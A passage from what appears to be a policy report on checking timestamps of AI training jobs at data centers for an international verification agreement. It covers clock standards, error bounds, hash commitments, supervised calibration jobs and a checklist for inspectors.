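Disturbance recorders capture voltages and currents when something goes wrong on a grid, and engineers combine recordings from many places to work out what failed first. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has a mandatory standard, PRC-028, for recorders at solar, wind and battery sites, and violations can lead to fines. According to the Electric Power Research Institute's *IEEE 2800 and PRC-028 DME Requirements for IBRs* (2024), recorders for the whole plant must stay within 1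 millisecond of UTC. Recorders on individual units may be off by up to 100 milliseconds, because carrying a precise time signal around the plant is difficult. The data need to remain available for only 20 calendar days.

Similar recorders may become more common at data centers. In May 2026, NERC (2026) issued an alert about large computing loads, including AI training. The alert, which covers fault recorders and other instruments among its subjects, applied to organizations already registered with NERC that deal with such loads. They had to report their progress by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

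If a grid company owns the recorder at a data center's connection point, the inspector has a record that the operator can't edit. But a fault recorder mainly captures disturbances, so it may not record the start of an ordinary job. With a 20-day retention period, the data would also be gone if the inspector learned of a problem a month later.

### What would work at a data center

The EU requirement to identify where each timestamp is applied suits data centers because a power reading can get its timestamp from the sensor, the driver or the collector. The US approach of counting every source of error toward one limit is also useful, and so is PRC-028's looser limit for equipment that is hard to synchronize.

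Requiring operators to report clock faults promptly would also help. If an operator must report any clock error above one second within three days, it has to do so before it knows which jobs the inspector will ask about. An operator that first mentions a clock failure when questioned about a job would have to explain why it did not report it earlier.

These rules mostly assume that firms want to comply. A dishonest operator could certify its clocks, keep accurate time and then edit the job table. Finance also has a safeguard that many data centers lack. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it to the same database, so neither can change the time it reports without contradicting the other. A training job, by contrast, may leave detailed records only with the operator.

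An international agreement would be harder to verify because, in the worst case Cankaya assumes, the inspected party is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies. The electricity company's copy of the meter data would then be no more independent than the operator's, so the inspector would need its own meter at the grid connection or records from a company in another country.

### Why microsecond clocks would hardly help

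At the example site, clock error makes up only a small part of most error bounds. The table shows the combined bounds when the inspector compares the job table with each of the other records. It shows them first with the operator's clocks improved from 0.1 seconds to one microsecond, then with the old clocks and the other record improved instead.

| Record compared with the job table | Current bound | With microsecond clocks | With a finer record | Change to the record |
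|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack power readings | 38.2 seconds | 38.0 seconds | 9.2 seconds | One reading every second |
| Network flow records | 63.2 seconds | 63.0 seconds | 13.2 seconds | Each record closes after 10 seconds |
| Utility meter | 912.1 seconds | 912.0 seconds | 72.1 seconds | One total every minute |
| Cloud bill | 3,602.2 seconds | 3,602.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds | Start and stop times to the second |

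Microsecond clocks would reduce the bound for the hourly bill by 0.2 seconds in an hour. Listing start and stop times on the bill would reduce that bound by a factor of more than 1,000. The utility meter's bound would fall by only 0.1 seconds because improving the operator's clocks doesn't affect the meter's clock.

Even if the rack units could respond reliably every second, differences in loading time would still scatter the start times by about 18 seconds.

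Relaxing the clock rule would do little harm. If the operator's clocks could be wrong by a full second, the bound for the rack readings would rise only from 38.2 seconds to 40. The European Commission uses similar reasoning for trades agreed by voice, which are already recorded after a delay, so a stricter clock limit would not necessarily make the records more meaningful. For a data center, 0.1 seconds is a sensible limit because ordinary NTP can meet it, but a tighter limit is not worth much money or negotiating effort.

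### Seven requirements for an agreement

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The requirements below should cost far less than that, so confidentiality is likely to be a more common objection than cost.

| Requirement | Falsification it counters | Cost or confidentiality burden | Weaker fallback |
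|---|---|---|---|
| A stated error bound for each record | Blaming a shifted entry on clock error after the inspector finds it | Some engineering time, and a notice whenever software changes | The inspector estimates the bounds from supervised jobs |
| Two independent time references | A live clock change across the whole site | A second clock, and a security review of its connection to the site | Signed time from outside servers, accurate to about ten seconds |
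| Synchronization logs kept for five years | A live clock change on one machine | Little storage, but the logs reveal machine names and restarts | Hourly summaries of the largest error, which the inspector can't check against raw measurements |
| Raw meter readings as well as totals | Shifted and stretched jobs whose errors cancel in a total | More storage, and readings that reveal when jobs start and pause | One-minute totals for each rack |
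| Utility and cloud records sent directly to the inspector | Common shifts and edited copies | The operator's consent, and exposure of customers and prices | The inspector reads the meter's running total at each visit |
| Hourly commitments | Backdated entries and later edits | Very little, if the operator adds a secret random number before hashing | Daily commitments, which leave up to a day for changes |
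| Supervised calibration jobs | Small false shifts that the operator has built into the normal delay | Computing time and access to the site | Test jobs that the operator runs alone at short notice |

The operator has a reason to state wide error bounds, because wide bounds leave more room for false times. The agreement should set a maximum bound for each type of record, and the inspector should compare the operator's figures with the results of supervised jobs. Each bound needs separate early and late limits.

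The site should use two time references, one chosen by each side, and log how far its clocks differ from both. A third reference would help show which one is wrong if the two disagree. An operator may reasonably object to connecting an inspector's device to its network, so the device could sit behind equipment that lets only time messages through.

**Synchronization logs.** A machine that polls a time server every 64 seconds makes about 490,000 measurements a year. At 150 bytes each, they take up 74 megabytes. If the example site has 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, a year of logs comes to about 92 gigabytes before compression. The operator can replace machine names with codes, as long as each machine has the same code in every record.

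An agreement has to require raw readings in advance because ordinary monitoring software often doesn't keep them. Pasianotto and colleagues note that such software tolerates gaps and keeps less detail as data age. Their system at Orfeo kept everything, and 28 days of readings came to 24 billion rows, or 366 gigabytes after compression. One reading per second from each of the example site's 10,000 accelerators would produce about the same number of rows in 28 days. If each row took as much space as at Orfeo, a full year would need less than 5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

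The operator can keep these readings on site, commit only their hashes, and later open batches that the inspector picks at random. If the operator has falsified 24 of a month's 720 hourly batches, opening 20 gives about a 50% chance of including a false one, and opening 100 gives about a 97% chance. The inspector must still recognize the false batch by comparing it with other records.

**Outside records.** The operator can authorize the electricity company to send its data directly to the inspector, and can hide prices and customer names on the cloud bill. At the example site, the customer has to send its copy of the bill. The fallback is to read the meter at each visit. This checks the total energy used between two dates but not when the site used it, so it could reveal missing energy but not a forty-minute shift.

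The earlier calibration job on 1,000 accelerators used 750 accelerator-hours. Four such jobs a month would use 3,000 accelerator-hours, or about 0.04% of the example site's capacity. The test program does simple arithmetic, so it reveals nothing about the operator's models. If the operator runs the test without supervision, the inspector has to date it from outside records, which is possible only if the test is large.

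Scher and Thiergart point out that greater physical access can often replace technical methods that are not yet ready. For example, an operator that refuses to release raw readings could instead accept more frequent visits, during which the inspector examines the readings on the operator's own machines.

The inspector should not accept every fallback at once. If the operator refuses both a second time reference and direct delivery of outside records, a common shift of a few minutes may leave no contradiction the inspector can find. An agreement should let the operator refuse one of these requirements only if the other is fully in place. Commitments take little effort and disclose so little that an operator would struggle to justify refusing them.

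The agreement also needs a procedure for mismatches, which can come from cheating or a fault. Cankaya warns that the checks deter less if cheaters can always blame a malfunction, but that treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. A trial period would let both sides learn which false alarms are common. They could then agree on how much the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation and how the investigation ends.

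### Checklist for judging a timing analysis

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the analysis give early and late limits for every record? | One clock accuracy figure stands in for all the errors. |
| Did the inspector work from the original timestamps? | The operator supplied only converted or averaged data. |
| Is at least one time source beyond the reach of the operator and its possible allies? | All the matching records come from the operator. |
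| Did the inspector set the false-alarm rate before seeing the results? | The threshold lies just above or below the disputed job's residual. |
| Does the normal delay come from supervised jobs? | The baseline includes the jobs under suspicion. |
| Did the inspector check the order of records as well as their times? | The analysis ignores job numbers, database changes and committed batches. |
| Did the inspector test innocent explanations against other records? | The analysis treats a mismatch as forgery, or accepts "clock error" without logs. |
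| Does the result include the computing that could still be hidden? | It reports "no anomalies" but gives no figure in accelerator-hours. |
| Does the analysis separate when work ran from what the work was? | It treats matching times as proof of the declared job. |
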